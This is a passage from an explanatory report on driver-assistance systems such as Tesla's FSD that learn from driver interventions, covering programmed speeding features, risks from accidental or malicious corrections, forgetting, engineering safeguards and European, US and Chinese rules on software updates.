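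Tesla programmed this behaviour and introduced it in October 2020. The company discussed it with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to disable it on 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the behaviour.

A car could learn the same habit from corrections. Suppose the car always stops fully, and impatient drivers press the accelerator just before it does. Behaviour cloning would copy the rolling stop, and Expert Intervention Learning would also label the last moments of proper braking as bad. This habit would be harder to remove than Tesla's feature, which Tesla could switch off and which had a list of conditions NHTSA could examine. A learned habit is spread across the network's parameters, so engineers might have to retrain the policy to remove it.

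The later dispute concerns how fast FSD drives. In the US, drivers can choose among profiles that range from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" from Mad Max than from the next fastest profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Some drivers reported that it exceeded speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information but stressed that the human is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, Carrier Management (2025) reported. Tesla added the profile deliberately, but it isn't publicly known whether engineers programmed its speeds or trained a network on faster drivers.

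In June, Claims Journal (2026) described the different settings that Europeans get. "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the traffic around it, and "Speed Offset" lets the driver choose how far the car may exceed the limit. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that regulators should reject two of FSD's speed functions. In November, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum offset, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the change lowers the highest speed the offset allows from 75 km/h to 55. The offset is a programmed setting too, since the driver chooses the number and Tesla sets the cap.

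In July 2026 the Belgian campaign group Johanna.be drove about 400 km with FSD. The car averaged 44 km/h in the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The screen often displayed a limit of 50 even after the system had recognised a 30 sign, so this speeding looks more like an error than a preference. The group also found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, though it tried to overtake cyclists where this is forbidden.

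A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry defended FSD as "a learning system that continuously processes new and additional information". This needn't mean that each car learns from its owner, because Tesla could retrain the software centrally and send it to every car. None of these cases shows a car that learned to speed from its owner's corrections, but they do show that a carmaker may offer drivers what they want even when it conflicts with traffic law. It is therefore risky to assume that engineers will filter such preferences out of the training data.

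In the bus study, the score for keeping to the speed limit fell from 99.99 to 99.39 after the policy learned to copy the drivers' corrections. A drop would make sense if drivers sometimes speed, but this one is small enough to be chance.

Carmakers argue that a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else goes faster may itself be dangerous. Tesla reported in a September 2026 study that cars with FSD match the speed of surrounding traffic. Research presented at a UN working-party meeting in 2023 linked large differences in speed on the same road to more crashes, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. But the presenter concluded that managing every vehicle's speed works better than managing only some, which gives little support for letting assisted cars speed. The carmakers' argument also doesn't address the risk to pedestrians in a 30 km/h zone.

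Engineers could also collect feedback from people outside the car. Fox and Ludvig (2024), in *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, asked people to judge how a simulated car behaved towards pedestrians at a crossing, and adjusted the car's reward to match. In experiments with 124 participants, judgements of the car improved strongly at first. The simulation was very simple, but the study collected information that no log of driver takeovers contains.

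### Accidental, careless and malicious corrections

The Porsche controller learned from accidental presses, and drivers found the results hard to undo. An intervention can also be a serious mistake. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports on a crash that US investigators examined in July. The override may not have caused the crash, but a car that copied every override would treat this one as an example of good driving.

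Learning only from repeated interventions, as Schwager and colleagues suggest, would filter out most accidental ones. Suppose a driver presses a pedal by accident on one in fifty passes of a certain bend. A car that learns from every press has a 2 per cent chance of learning something false on each pass. If it waits until the driver has intervened on at least three of four passes, the chance that accidents alone will trigger learning falls to about one in 32,000. However, the car would learn more slowly, and it would still learn from a driver who speeds through the bend every day.

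When many drivers train one policy, a careless or malicious driver can affect other people's cars. A few bad corrections among millions can still form a majority at one place. If a fleet has recorded 20 takeovers at a quiet junction and one person made 12 of them, that person largely decides what the policy learns there. Counting each driver only once per place would reduce that person's share to one in nine if the other eight takeovers came from eight different drivers, but it wouldn't stop a group acting together.

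The replay test offers some protection, because it discards takeovers where the car was driving well. It doesn't check what the person did after taking over, so if the car made a real mistake and the person then drove badly on purpose, that driving could still end up in the training data. This risk is plausible, but its size is unknown, and there appears to be no public record of anyone sabotaging a production car's training data this way.

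### A car that changes without telling the driver

A supervising driver relies on expectations of how the car will behave. Someone who has learned that the car slows down early for a certain bend may see no reason to act until the car is almost there. If the car has since learned to brake later, the driver may take over needlessly. Expecting the car to brake late is more dangerous, because the driver may wait while the car fails to brake at all.

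Schwager and colleagues tested their controller only in a simulator, so its effect on crashes is unknown. They suggest telling customers that the car learns, since drivers may feel unsafe if it behaves in ways they don't understand.

Under a Dutch decision, Tesla's offset now returns to zero each time the car starts instead of adapting to the driver, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report. This keeps an earlier setting from surprising the next driver, but a driver who always wants the same offset has to set it again on every trip, which is the effort an adaptive controller is meant to save.

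### Losing old skills

Retraining on takeovers can damage driving that was already good, a problem researchers call forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a change that improves the car's response to a pedestrian may also alter how it passes a parked van. If the new training data contains no parked vans, the loss won't measure the damage.

When Yang and colleagues trained the bus policy to copy corrections and added safe variants of each scene, its score for staying within the drivable area fell from 98.6 to 92.2 per cent. Copying the original corrections alone did not have this effect, so the artificial variants probably caused the drop. In tests by Ren and colleagues, direct imitation also made the car slightly worse at handling cut-ins.

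Both studies tested retrained policies on scenes from past takeovers, where the old policy had struggled. These tests can miss a decline in ordinary driving, and even a small decline can matter because ordinary scenes are so common. Suppose a car meets one difficult scene and 10,000 ordinary ones in 10,000 km. Ren and colleagues' full method raised success from 71 to 82 per cent, which would prevent 0.11 failures over that distance. If retraining also made the car fail in one more of every 50,000 ordinary scenes, it would add 0.2 failures, so the car would fail more often overall.

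Engineers would need to test hundreds of thousands of ordinary scenes to detect a decline that small. Ren and colleagues used 154 recordings of ordinary driving, but only to check how closely the scorer's chosen paths matched the human's. They didn't report how the retrained car drove in those scenes.

### Safeguards

Engineers can act at several stages. Before training, they can sort drivers' interventions by reason, so that harmless preferences affect only that driver's car and accidental presses affect no cars. Some interventions will be misclassified, though. Schwager's classifier often confused drivers who like slow turns with drivers reacting to traffic.

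A hard limit protects against some of these mistakes. If $v_{\text{learned}}$ is the speed that the car has learned and $v_{\text{limit}}$ the legal maximum, the car aims for

$$v=\min(v_{\text{learned}},\ v_{\text{limit}}).$$

The car will not learn to speed by itself, however often the driver presses the accelerator. But the rule works only if the car knows the correct limit. In Brussels, a car that displayed a limit of 50 in a 30 zone could have followed the rule and still driven at 50. Drivers who want to speed will also keep intervening, so a car with this rule may have a higher intervention rate than one without it.

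During training, engineers can restrict what changes, as Ren and colleagues do by replacing recorded paths only just before a takeover and retraining only part of the network. Yang and colleagues limit forgetting by minimising

$$w_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}+w_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}+w_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{stability}},$$

where the last term grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. A large $w_3$ protects old skills but leaves less room to fix faults. *Advancing autonomy through lifelong learning*, a survey, lists other approaches, such as Gradient Episodic Memory, which stores examples of earlier tasks and avoids changes that would increase the error on them.

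After training, the new policy goes through a closed-loop regression test, in which it has to drive scenes that the old one handled well. In Yang and colleagues' design, a new policy must pass tests on both ordinary scenes and past takeovers. If it fails, the buses keep the old policy and continue collecting data.

The last safeguard is staged release, in which the company sends an update to a small share of cars, watches the results, and withdraws it if something goes wrong. This works best for frequent faults. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 1,000 km in a month, and the old software has one serious crash per million kilometres. An update that doubled the risk would have a 14 per cent chance of producing no serious crashes that month, while the old software would have a 26 per cent chance of producing two or more. The company would need many more kilometres, or a more common warning sign such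 as hard braking, to detect the difference in risk.

### What regulators require

European regulators must approve a type of car before its maker can sell it, and many of their checks come from UN regulations. ETSC's *Briefing* explains that UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which can control steering and speed together but which the law treats as help for a human driver. The system has to check that the driver stays engaged, and the maker has to monitor the system in use and report safety-critical events.

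UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have an audited process for managing software updates. Before each update, the carmaker must check whether the change affects anything regulators have approved. If it does, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval. The carmaker must also tell the owner what the update changes. When Tesla lowered its speed offset, RDW assessed the change and decided that the existing approval still applied.

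RDW approved FSD (now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe) in April 2026 through an exemption procedure, and by November ten EU countries allowed it. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said the member states might vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the vote succeeds, the European Commission must immediately propose matching amendments to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objects that such a far-reaching decision is made behind closed doors.

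According to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026), RDW receives monthly reports on the system and said in November that it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April. This is weak evidence of safety without figures for the distance driven and the number of incidents.

China has a mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Since 2025, carmakers have also had to register updates with the industry ministry before sending them to cars. Regulators published a draft safety standard for level 2 systems in September 2025.

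In the US, carmakers certify their own cars and need no approval before releasing an update. NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards and, if necessary, orders a recall. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. The investigation into FSD's performance in poor visibility has reached that stage. A recall is often just another update. In 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars under pressure from NHTSA, partly because FSD didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

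None of these rules appears to have been written for a car that keeps learning from its owner. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, including changes to its settings. A car that adjusts its own speed profile after each trip receives no package, so it is unclear whether each adjustment counts as an update. Regulators could approve the learning method itself, with fixed limits on what it may change, and require the maker to show that the car stays within them.

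American recalls would face a similar difficulty. A manufacturer reports on the recall form what percentage of the cars have the defect. Tesla could report 100 per cent for the rolling stop, because every affected car had the same programmed function. If each car had learned from its own driver, only some would roll through stop signs, and Tesla would have to examine what each car had learned before it could fill in the form.
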